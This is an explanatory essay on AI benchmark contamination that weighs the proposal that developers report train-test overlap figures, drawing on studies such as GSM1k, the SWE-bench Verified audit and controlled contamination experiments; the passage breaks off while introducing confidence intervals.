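# Should AI Benchmark Scores Be Published with Train-Test Overlap Figures?

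## What train-test overlap is and what developers are being asked to report

Train-test overlap is how much of the material in a test of an AI model also appears in the data its developer used to train it. The problem is most acute for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because developers train them on text from much of the public web, which also contains many of the tests researchers use to compare them. A model whose training data included the questions, and perhaps the answers, can do well on a test for reasons that have little to do with skill. Developers routinely publish test scores, but often without saying how much of each test was in the training data. In October 2024, Zhang, Klyman and five colleagues at Stanford University argued in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that developers should report this overlap alongside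 their scores.

### What readers take a score to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Each question or task is a test item, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, treats each benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon", often an ability that nobody can measure directly. In its worked example, GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

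The answers to those problems are already known, so a model's score matters as evidence of how it would do on other problems of the same kind. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities, so a model that scores high on mathematics problems is assumed to be able to reason mathematically. Company heads make the same assumption when they talk to investors. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, technology chief executives now tell shareholders how their models did on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

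Inferring a model's ability from its benchmark score can go wrong for many reasons. Researchers use the term construct validity, borrowed from psychological testing, for the degree to which a score supports the claims people base on it. Train-test overlap threatens one part of the inference from score to ability, the generalization from test items to problems the model was not trained on.

### From one designer to two parties

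For decades, standard experimental practice protected that step. A benchmark's designer collected examples with known answers and split them into a training set and a test set. Researchers fitted their models to the training set, then measured them on the test set, which they had not used for fitting.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, state the underlying statistical assumption that all training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution *D*, a single source that yields each kind of problem with a fixed frequency. The true accuracy *A(f)* of a model *f* is the probability that it correctly answers a fresh example from *D*. If the *n* test examples are fresh draws that played no part in fitting *f*, the share it answers correctly is an unbiased estimate of *A(f)*. This estimate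 has some random error, which shrinks as *n* grows, but it is not systematically too high or too low. If the researchers fitted *f* to the test examples, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The share correct may then reflect how well *f* reproduces those examples, and *A(f)* could be much lower.

In this period, machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statistical doctrine was to lock them in a vault, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay puts it. This did less damage than one might expect. Researchers had reused ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, for years when a group collected new test data for it. Sculley and colleagues report, with some surprise, that the models ranked in much the same order as before. One plausible reason is that the training set was still a known file that did not contain the test set.

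Language models ended that arrangement. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the developer of a model now chooses the training data and often keeps it private, while somebody else designs the test and often publishes it. The test's designer doesn't control the training data, and a reader of the score usually can't inspect it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay compares the result to an exam for which some students have crammed more than others, so the weaker student may score higher.

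Sculley and colleagues add that the meaning of "unseen" has shifted. Under the older assumption, a test example could closely resemble a training example by chance. This did no harm, because future examples would resemble the training set just as often. People who ask whether a language model can reason want to see it succeed on problems unlike anything in its training data, which is a stricter standard.

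### Three routes into the training data

Zhang and colleagues give three ways in which overlap arises. The simplest is copying from the web. Benchmark designers post their files on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share code and data, and the software that gathers web text for training collects those files too. Blocking the original files would not be enough, because people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that preserve the structure of a problem, as well as the question-and-answer collections that developers use in later stages of training. It also lists deliberate insertion of test items to raise a model's leaderboard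 rank, but Bean and colleagues expect contamination to occur even where developers act in good faith.

Overlap can also arise without a leak, when the designer builds the test from public text. Zhang and colleagues cite SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark with questions about Wikipedia passages. Its designers can withhold some of the questions, but the passages stay on Wikipedia. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe a private test in clinical genomics whose author wrote the questions from published case reports. Even if the author never releases the test, a model may still retrieve the answers from the reports. Building on existing material is common. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams and other pre-existing sources.

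The remaining route is testing itself. To run a benchmark on a company's model, a researcher sends the company the questions, and the company may store them and train a later model on them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4 and OpenAI's API, which other software uses to query the model. ChatGPT's web interface would be a better example, because *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's data policy in 2023 allowed the company to train on conversations there but excluded queries through the API.

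Researchers can expose test data to a developer just by testing its model through the web interface. Balloccu and colleagues identified 212 relevant papers, from late November 2022 to early October 2023, that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, about 42%, researchers used the web interface, sending a total of roughly 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, in some cases with the correct answers attached. OpenAI's terms permitted it to train on this data, but nobody outside the company could say how much of it was used for training. Sculley and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, treating a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model.

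### Overlap, contamination and validity statistics

Zhang and colleagues define train-test overlap as "the extent to which the evaluation test data appears in the training data". It is a matter of degree and is specific to one model and one benchmark. A model might have almost no overlap with one test and a great deal with another, so a single figure for the whole model would be of little use to someone interpreting a particular score.

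Many researchers call train-test overlap contamination. Sculley and colleagues, for instance, use that word whenever test data appears in training data. Zhang and colleagues chose "overlap" because they don't consider it necessarily bad. When they compared a range of benchmarks with the Pile, a large public training set, some of the matches were test questions. Others were quotations from news articles, standard legal phrases or, in one programming benchmark, the letters of the alphabet in order, which don't reveal any answers.

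The term "contamination" also carries blame. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists data contamination among "wrongful practices", alongside training on the test data. Developers are presumably more willing to publish a figure for "overlap" than one that seems to admit wrongdoing.

"Contamination" is still useful in a narrower sense, meaning overlap or any other prior access to answers that lets a model score by a route other than the ability being tested. Angulo and colleagues insist that prior access alone is not contamination, and that whether it becomes so depends on what the score is claimed to show. A training set full of boiling points does not spoil a quiz meant to test recall of them, but it does spoil one meant to test whether a model can work them out from chemical structure. Their own example is of two students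 who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Contamination can also occur with no overlap in the training data, as when a model with web access looks up the answers during the test.

Telling the two students apart requires information beyond the score, and Angulo and colleagues argue that this information should be published with it. A result depends on the system, the software that runs the test, the effort spent eliciting the system's best performance, the sample of items and contamination, but current practice is to publish only the model's name and the score. A validity statistic is a figure published with a score to show how far the score supports the claim drawn from it. The confidence interval, which expresses the uncertainty that comes from limited samples, is the familiar example, and Zhang and colleagues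 want overlap figures to become another.

### What the proposal asks for

Zhang and colleagues first planned a common protocol under which developers would run the same scripts against the same benchmarks, so that readers could compare the resulting figures. A few companies showed interest, including Writer, Meta and Cohere, but the protocol was not widely adopted, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives for transparency. They now argue for a less ambitious baseline and leave standardisation for later.

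In a paper published at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) say that developers should release "train-test overlap statistics and/or training data" every time they publish scores on a public test set. This wording has not changed since the paper's first version.

The duty applies when a developer publishes scores on public tests, and it covers only the benchmarks the developer chooses to cite. It does not cover programmes such as the one that NIST, the US standards institute, has announced, in which volunteers submit models for testing on sequestered data. A developer can comply by releasing its training data, by publishing an overlap report, or by doing both. Releasing the data lets anyone compute the overlap with any public test. An overlap report lets the developer keep the data private, and states how much overlap it found for each cited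 benchmark and by what method.

Developers choose which method to use and where to publish the result, which might be in a transparency report or the document that accompanies the model's release. Zhang and colleagues decline to say which method is best, but the criteria they used to survey 30 models set a minimum. A developer must report a number for each test set that is specific enough to be meaningful, and clearly describe how it arrived at that number. If the developer removed test material from its data before training, the number may be an implicit zero.

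The proposal asks developers only to disclose overlap. A developer that found heavy overlap could fully meet the request by publishing the figure, without changing its headline score. Zhang and colleagues are trying to establish a professional norm, and they neither ask for a law nor name an enforcer. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluation were only beginning to emerge in January 2026.

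### The argument, step by step

Zhang and colleagues argue in continuous prose and leave some steps unstated. With those steps filled in, the case has six premises.

1. Readers take a benchmark score as evidence of a model's ability on unseen problems.
2. Overlap can raise the score by an unknown amount without raising that ability.
3. So readers cannot properly interpret a score that comes without overlap information.
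4. Only the developer can measure the overlap.
5. The developer can do so at bearable cost and without revealing its training data.
6. Whoever publishes a claim owes readers what they need to interpret it.

A developer that publishes results on a public benchmark should publish its overlap figures for that benchmark, release the training data, or do both.

The third premise is an interim conclusion meant to follow from the first two, as an example shows. Suppose a model answers 80 items correctly on a test of 100. If overlap played no part, we would estimate that it can solve about 80% of new problems of that kind. But if 50 of the items were in its training data and it simply reproduced those answers, it solved only 30 of the other 50, and the better estimate is 60%. The published score is 80 in both cases. The general concern is shared outside Stanford. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language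 Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or format may score higher than they would on unseen data. How large the effect tends to be is a separate question, but an important one, because if it were reliably tiny, readers could interpret the score well enough without the overlap figure.

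The fourth premise places the duty to report on the developer in particular. Zhang and colleagues write that third parties cannot "directly measure" overlap without access to the training data, but third parties might still estimate it indirectly from a model's behaviour. The argument therefore also needs the claim that such estimates are not good enough, because otherwise readers could get the figure from outsiders.

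Zhang and colleagues address cost and secrecy with the protocol from their earlier work. The developer uses its own machines to compare its private training data with the public tests, and shares only the resulting statistics. They acknowledge that this comparison is the expensive part, since training sets often run to several terabytes.

The sixth premise is the only moral one. Zhang and colleagues never state it as a principle, but they imply it when they remark that statisticians are expected to release confidence intervals with their results. The other five premises alone establish only that readers lack information the developer could supply. The sixth premise also explains why the duty to report overlap applies only to developers who publish benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues left the Chinese company Baidu out of their survey because it had published no results on public language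 benchmarks.

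## What a score means when the overlap is unknown

The least controversial of the first three premises is that readers treat scores as evidence of ability. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that AI companies promote new models with coding scores and that other businesses use those scores to decide which tools to buy. That would make little sense if a score only showed how a model did on the particular items in the test. It is harder to say how far overlap can raise a score, and whether the resulting doubt makes scores impossible to interpret without an overlap figure.

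### The score as a mixture

Suppose that a share *a* of a benchmark's items appeared in a model's training data. The model solves a fraction *q* of these seen items and a fraction *p* of the unseen ones. On a test of *n* items, it gets *anq* seen items and (1 − *a*)*np* unseen items right. Dividing the total by *n* gives the reported score *s*:

*s* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *aq*

Someone who wants to know how the model would do on new problems is after *p*, but the developer publishes *s*. Rearranging the formula gives

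*p* = (*s* − *aq*) / (1 − *a*)

so the reader also needs *a* and *q*. For a published score of 80%, the answer varies a good deal:

| Share of items seen (*a*) | *p* if the model always solves seen items | *p* if exposure has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 80% |
| 30% | 71.4% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, *q* equals *p*, so the score is accurate however much of the test the model saw. The formula is equivalent to *s* − *p* = *a*(*q* − *p*), so the inflation is the share of items seen multiplied by the difference that seeing them makes. The inflation is therefore small if the model saw only a few of the items, even if seeing them helped a lot.

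Strong models also have less to gain from overlap. A model that can solve 95% of new problems gains at most 1.5 points from having seen 30% of the test, whereas one that can solve 40% could gain up to 18.

### What publishing the overlap would add

If *a* is unknown, a score of 80% is compatible with any *p* from 0 to 80%, assuming that exposure never makes a model worse. For *p* to be 0, the model must have seen at least 80% of the test and be unable to solve anything else. Publishing *a* narrows the range to between (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) and *s*. If the developer reports 10% overlap, *p* must lie between 77.8% and 80%, which is narrow enough for most purposes. If it reports 50%, the range is 60% to 80%, and readers learn mainly that there may be a problem.

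In that situation a clean-subset score is more useful. The developer measures *p* directly by recomputing the score on only the items for which it found no overlap. Ganhotra similarly asks coding leaderboards for leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Suppose a model scores 80% overall and 75% on the clean subset, and 30% of the items were in its training data. It must then have solved 91.7% of those items, and the natural conclusion is that exposure added five points to its overall score.

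That conclusion assumes that the seen and unseen items are equally difficult. If the seen items happened to be easier, the model might have solved 91.7% of them anyway. Exposure would then have added nothing, and 80% would be the right estimate for the full test. The published figures would be the same in both cases. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt the assumption, since seen and unseen items may differ in difficulty, format, popularity and the amount of related material in the training data. A clean subset is also smaller than the full test, so chance has more influence on its score.

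Researchers can separate exposure from difficulty either by writing new items that match the old ones or by controlling which items a model sees in training. Neither method was used in the two best-known cases involving commercial models.

### Codeforces and SWE-bench Verified

In 2023 OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming competitions, and said that there was no contamination. Zhang and colleagues cite a later Twitter post showing that GPT-4 solved all ten problems in a set from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. In the formula, *q* was 100% and *p* was 0, so *s* equals *a*, and the score on a mixed set of such problems would have been the proportion of old ones.

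Ten problems is a tiny sample, and nobody had matched the old and new problems for difficulty. Still, it is hard to attribute a fall from ten out of ten to zero to chance or slightly harder questions. The model is long obsolete, and the case is now mainly a historical example of how bad the problem can get.

The more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Developers widely quoted scores on it until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for abandoning it.

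One reason was that many of the hidden tests were flawed. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation that the description didn't mention, such as a function with a specific name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. These faults are unrelated to training data, and they make scores too low because correct solutions fail.

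The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each problem over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they remembered. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The audit gives no figure for how many of the 500 problems each model had seen, so it shows only that *a* was above zero.

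Both findings apply to 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible but GPT-5.2 solved. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. Tests that no one can pass honestly are therefore good at detecting prior knowledge, though they were not designed to do so. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar discovery by the research organisation Transluce, which found Claude 3.5 "solving" broken computer-security exercises with memorised answers.

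If prior exposure explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. That estimate is probably too high, since the model may have guessed some of the missing details. But even half that effect would matter, because the best published score had risen by only six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probes found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

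### A fresh copy of a school arithmetic test

A cleaner way to estimate inflation is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. If the tests are equally difficult, the score on the new one estimates *p*, and the difference between the scores estimates the inflation, even if nobody knows *a*.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. (This is Hugh Zhang of Scale AI, who led the work, not Andy Zhang, who led the Stanford proposal.) Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K examples and had to write new problems that took the same number of steps to solve. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers disagreed. The team then selected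 problems so that the size of the answers also matched GSM8K.

The team then checked how well GSM1k matched GSM8K. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five did so 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. Two models trained before GSM8K came out did about equally well on both tests.

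Scores fell by up to about eight percentage points on the new problems, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. The leading models of mid-2024, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models may have done well because their developers were more careful about contamination, or because the models were good enough at school arithmetic that remembering a few answers made no difference. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for just one model. That explanation fits the formula, in which inflation shrinks as *p* approaches 100%, so a small drop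 on an easy test does not guarantee a small drop on a hard one.

The drops that did occur may not all be due to overlap. If they were, the models with the biggest drops should also assign a high probability to the GSM8K text, a sign that they had seen it in training. The team found only a modest relationship between the two. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned the text a relatively low probability, and the team suspects that answers leaked in indirectly through a later stage of training. The Llemma models' public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores showed almost no inflation. Developers can also produce a drop without any overlap, by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

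*Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a gap between scores on the two tests could come from imperfect matching, or from GSM1k being harder in some unmeasured way. It proposes checking whether a simple classifier can tell the two sets of questions apart.

A drop of eight points on a new test doesn't prove contamination on its own, because the new test may be harder. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated ImageNet's original procedure for collecting test images as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, although the models had not trained on the old test images. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, since they could recover the original scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest ones. The stronger evidence from GSM1k is that some models' scores dropped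 and others' didn't, since a harder test should have lowered most of them.

Small samples are another source of error. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated an experiment that gave models altered versions of GSM8K problems, and found a statistically significant effect in only 40% of models. Among 13 Gemma and Phi models, five had a significant drop in accuracy before correcting for the number of comparisons, but only Phi-2 did afterward. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 40%.

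### Adding test items to training on purpose

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model themselves and decide which test items to include in the training data. They know *a*, and they can hold back comparable items to measure *p*.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and split them into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of training and scattered the others, with their answers, through the training text, repeating each question between 4 and 144 times. They also removed near-duplicates, because they found that every benchmark contained some questions that gave away the answers to others. The table gives the percentage of questions that models of four sizes then answered correctly. A model's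 size is its number of parameters, the values that training sets.

| Model size (parameters) | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

The held-out column gives *p* and the others give *q*. Four copies raised the largest model's accuracy by more than 15 points, and with 144 copies even the smallest model answered nearly every question correctly. For the 774-million-parameter model, Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add as much as three points, although 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of its training text.

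Multiple-choice questions may be a special case, because the model only has to prefer the right option to the wrong ones, whereas many current tests require it to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) therefore used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained separate models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test.

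With up to ten copies of the test in the training data, scores stayed close to those of a model trained without the test. At around 100 copies, they rose sharply towards the maximum. Scores fell back to the baseline when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which showed that the models had learned nothing general. Choosing words more randomly, at a temperature of 1 instead of 0, also reduced the score of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones.

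So ten copies can raise scores a lot on a multiple-choice test but hardly at all on a test with written answers. These models were extremely small, however, and could solve almost none of the problems without having trained on them. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so a commercial model could need far fewer copies for a large gain.

Singh used a method that avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. He created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers, where the right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that no one could work out from the task. He then trained two versions of each model using adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. One version was trained on half of the tasks and their facts, and the other on the rest. Comparing the two versions on the same task measures the effect of exposure, because the task itself doesn't change.

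Exposure raised accuracy in every case. Mistral 7B gained 3.2 percentage points on database queries and 7.2 on Python tasks, while Gemma 4 31B gained 10.7 and 4.3. These are values of *q* − *p*, so on a test where the model had seen only 30% of the items, the published score would rise by about one to three points. The experiment used deliberate, late-stage training with 32 repetitions of each training example, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a model comes across a test by accident on the web.

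### When the effect fades

There is good evidence that models forget test items they were trained on, so overlap may not always ruin a score. Bordt and colleagues found that the effect of the test items shrank as they increased the amount of other training text. They compared that amount with the "Chinchilla" rule, named after an earlier model, which recommends about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each parameter. In a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points when the model was trained on twice the recommended amount, but had no measurable effect at 15 times that amount.

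To test whether forgetting was responsible, they put all the copies into one early stretch of training and then continued with fresh text. After five more Chinchilla lengths, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. The text had to be fresh, because part of the advantage remained when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead.

They found much the same in OLMo-7B, a larger model with seven billion parameters and public training data. They took a partly trained copy and trained it on four benchmarks, four times each, and its average accuracy rose by 17 points. They then continued ordinary training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. The remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant on two of the benchmarks and was about two points on the other two.

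Developers train many current models for far longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. OLMo-7B's original training run was 17.5 times the recommended length, and that of Meta's Llama 3 70B was more than ten times. Bordt and colleagues conclude that in runs like these, individual examples quite likely don't matter.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and confirmed that the benefit grows with the number of copies and fades with further training. However, the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five Chinchilla lengths. The effect of the fewest copies was also significant, but the effects of the numbers in between were not. This is probably because the groups of questions differed slightly in difficulty, which shows how easily the assumption of equal difficulty can fail, even in a planned experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training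 on fresh data weakens the effect of contamination on tests with written answers.

Forgetting depends on when the test appeared in training and how often. Bordt and colleagues found that questions spread evenly through training had the strongest effect, more than those concentrated near the end. A popular benchmark that people have copied across the web will probably be spread out this way. The researchers also estimated from published training settings that OLMo-7B had likely forgotten the first 40% of its training, but Llama 3 405B, the largest model they considered, only the first 10%. When developers use test-like questions in the final stages of training, the model has little further training in which to forget them.

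Developers' own estimates of the effect of contamination also vary. According to Bordt and colleagues, OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 technical report that contamination had very little effect overall, while Meta estimated in its Llama 3 report gains of up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another.

On this evidence, the second premise is sound. Overlap can raise a score without raising ability, and the effect ranges from nothing to more than 50 points depending on the model, the test, the number of copies and the timing. Someone who knows only the score cannot tell how large the effect was.

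### Does a missing figure make a score uninterpretable?

Zhang and colleagues write that evaluations "cannot be correctly interpreted without knowledge of train-test overlap". A sceptic could reply that all measurements have some error, and that an uncertain one can still be informative. A thermometer that might read a few degrees too high is still useful for telling summer from winter. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) take roughly this view in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They hold that high scores need interpretation but are still useful evidence if readers consider contamination along with other problems.

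A reader who sees that one model scored 80% on GSM8K and another scored 15% learns something about their arithmetic, even without an overlap figure. Outside evidence can also limit how much overlap could have inflated a score, as GSM1k did. Nobody has found a drop of more than eight points from GSM8K scores, so it would be odd to treat 80% as compatible with no ability at all.

But this kind of outside evidence exists for only a few benchmarks, and it takes time to produce. When a developer announces a new model with scores on a dozen tests, most of those tests usually have no matched fresh version. If exposure only ever helps, ignoring it always makes models look better than they are, so averaging over many contaminated tests does not cancel out the error.

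Publishing *a* does not automatically make a score interpretable. Singh argues that readers need to know how much test material in the training data changed the score, which they cannot work out just from knowing whether it was there. An overlap of 50% could inflate a score by 20 points or not at all. Zhang and colleagues say that overlap statistics would have made it clear that overlap contributed significantly to GPT-4's Codeforces result. The statistics would certainly have raised that suspicion, but confirming it took a comparison of old and new problems.

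A weaker version of the third premise is easier to defend: without overlap information, readers can't put a useful limit on how much of a score is due to exposure. A low overlap figure is enough to set that limit, as in the example where 10% overlap leaves a range of just over two points. If the figure is high, readers also need a clean-subset score or some other estimate of the effect. The weaker premise is enough to show that the missing figure matters, but a request for "overlap statistics" may get readers less than they need when overlap is high, which is the case that worries them most.

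### Do rankings survive?

Another objection is that absolute scores never meant much, and people mostly use benchmarks to compare models. If every model has seen the test to a similar extent, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same.

Evidence from before language models strongly supports this. When Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on their new images, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, but it only slipped from first place to third. AlexNet, which had started the boom in image recognition, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. Models with higher scores on the old test lost slightly less on the new one. If years of competition had merely tuned them to the old images, one would expect them to have lost more.

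In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but accuracy figures do not, so rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web images to make it as different from ImageNet as possible. The important models of the ImageNet era ranked in the same order on it as on ImageNet.

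Hardt does not extend this reassurance to language models. He writes that the extent to which a model has encountered data similar to the test "threatens the validity of model rankings". He proposes giving all models the same task-specific training before testing them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview about his new book, reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

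The formula shows what is at stake. If two models have true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the difference between their published scores is

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) + [*a*₁(*q*₁ − *p*₁) − *a*₂(*q*₂ − *p*₂)]

The expression in square brackets is the difference between the two models' inflation. The ranking is wrong whenever the weaker model's extra inflation is larger than its real disadvantage. This difference may not be zero even when both models have the same overlap, because one may benefit from it more than the other.

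Xiao and Cheng (2026) provide the best evidence that the bracket is usually small, in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They ranked 47 public models by their answers to four benchmarks, once in the original wording and once in paraphrase. A model should do better on the original if it has memorised the item, and equally well on both if it has the skill. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. A comparison with newly written items gave a correlation of 0.972. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed a clear advantage for one model over the others, the largest for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

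Their method could detect contamination. They had data on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. When they added these models to the GSM8K ranking, one fell 17 places and another fell 10 after the switch to paraphrased items. In a simulation, the ranking changed little until half of the models had an extra advantage of about 16 percentage points on half of the items.

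The study covers open models released by 2024, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, but none of the leading commercial ones. Its method can't detect contamination that affects all models equally, and a developer could defeat it by also training on paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng say it probably also misses some contamination in models trained to reason at length. A correlation across 47 models of very different ability mostly reflects the large gaps between good and bad ones. A three-place change in rank, which matters little in the middle of such a list, matters a good deal at the top.

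Some other comparisons have come out quite differently. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events on a prediction market. The events were already over, so the outcomes might have appeared in the training data of more recent models. On the full set of questions, the large commercial models had an advantage of 35.8% over small ones. On questions whose answers were unknown until after all the models' training had ended, the advantage was 8.9%. The ranking of individual models was also only moderately stable between the two sets. The clean set had just 94 questions, which may have differed in difficulty from the full set, so some of the change in ranking is probably noise. But there is a clear reason to expect unequal contamination here, because the models' training data ended at dates ranging from March 2023 to August 2025.

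Deliberate cheating can reverse a ranking. In an experiment in *CoEval* (2026), a very small model memorised 200 science questions and scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) found that even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could get strong leaderboard scores by training on public test sets.

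The same overlap can also inflate two equally able models' scores by different amounts, without any cheating. In Singh's experiment, Mistral and Gemma both guessed at random, getting about 25% right, on tasks whose answers they had not seen. After the same amount of exposure to the answers, Gemma led by 7.6 points on database queries and Mistral led by 2.6 points on Python tasks. These figures are only a rough guide because Singh used different technical settings for each combination.

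Differences of that size are more than enough to change the order at the top of a leaderboard. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found that neighbouring systems in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests, so their ranking is fragile even without contamination. The ranking objection is therefore strongest when models are far apart, which is when readers least need a benchmark. When models are close, the objection assumes that they have had similar exposure to the test data, and readers can't check this unless the developers publish their overlap.

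Some decisions depend on a model's score rather than its rank. A company that wants a model to handle its bug reports needs to know whether the model will fix 80% of them or 60%, even if it is the best one available. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified in its Preparedness Framework, its system for managing serious risks from its models, to track and forecast how fast the models' ability to do software engineering on their own was growing. If every model's score were ten points too high, the ranking would still be correct, but the scores would overstate what the models could do.

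## How far the comparison with confidence intervals holds

Zhang and colleagues argue from the moral premise that whoever publishes a claim owes readers what they need to interpret it. This premise depends on their comparison of overlap figures with confidence intervals. If the two are alike, the proposal only asks developers to do what other researchers already do.

### What a 95% confidence interval covers

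Like Sculley and colleagues, Miller (2024) assumes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the test items are a random draw from a much larger population of questions. Another draw would have given a slightly different score. Sampling error is this chance variation around the model's true average.

When each item is simply right or wrong, Miller's formula for the standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

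*SE* = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

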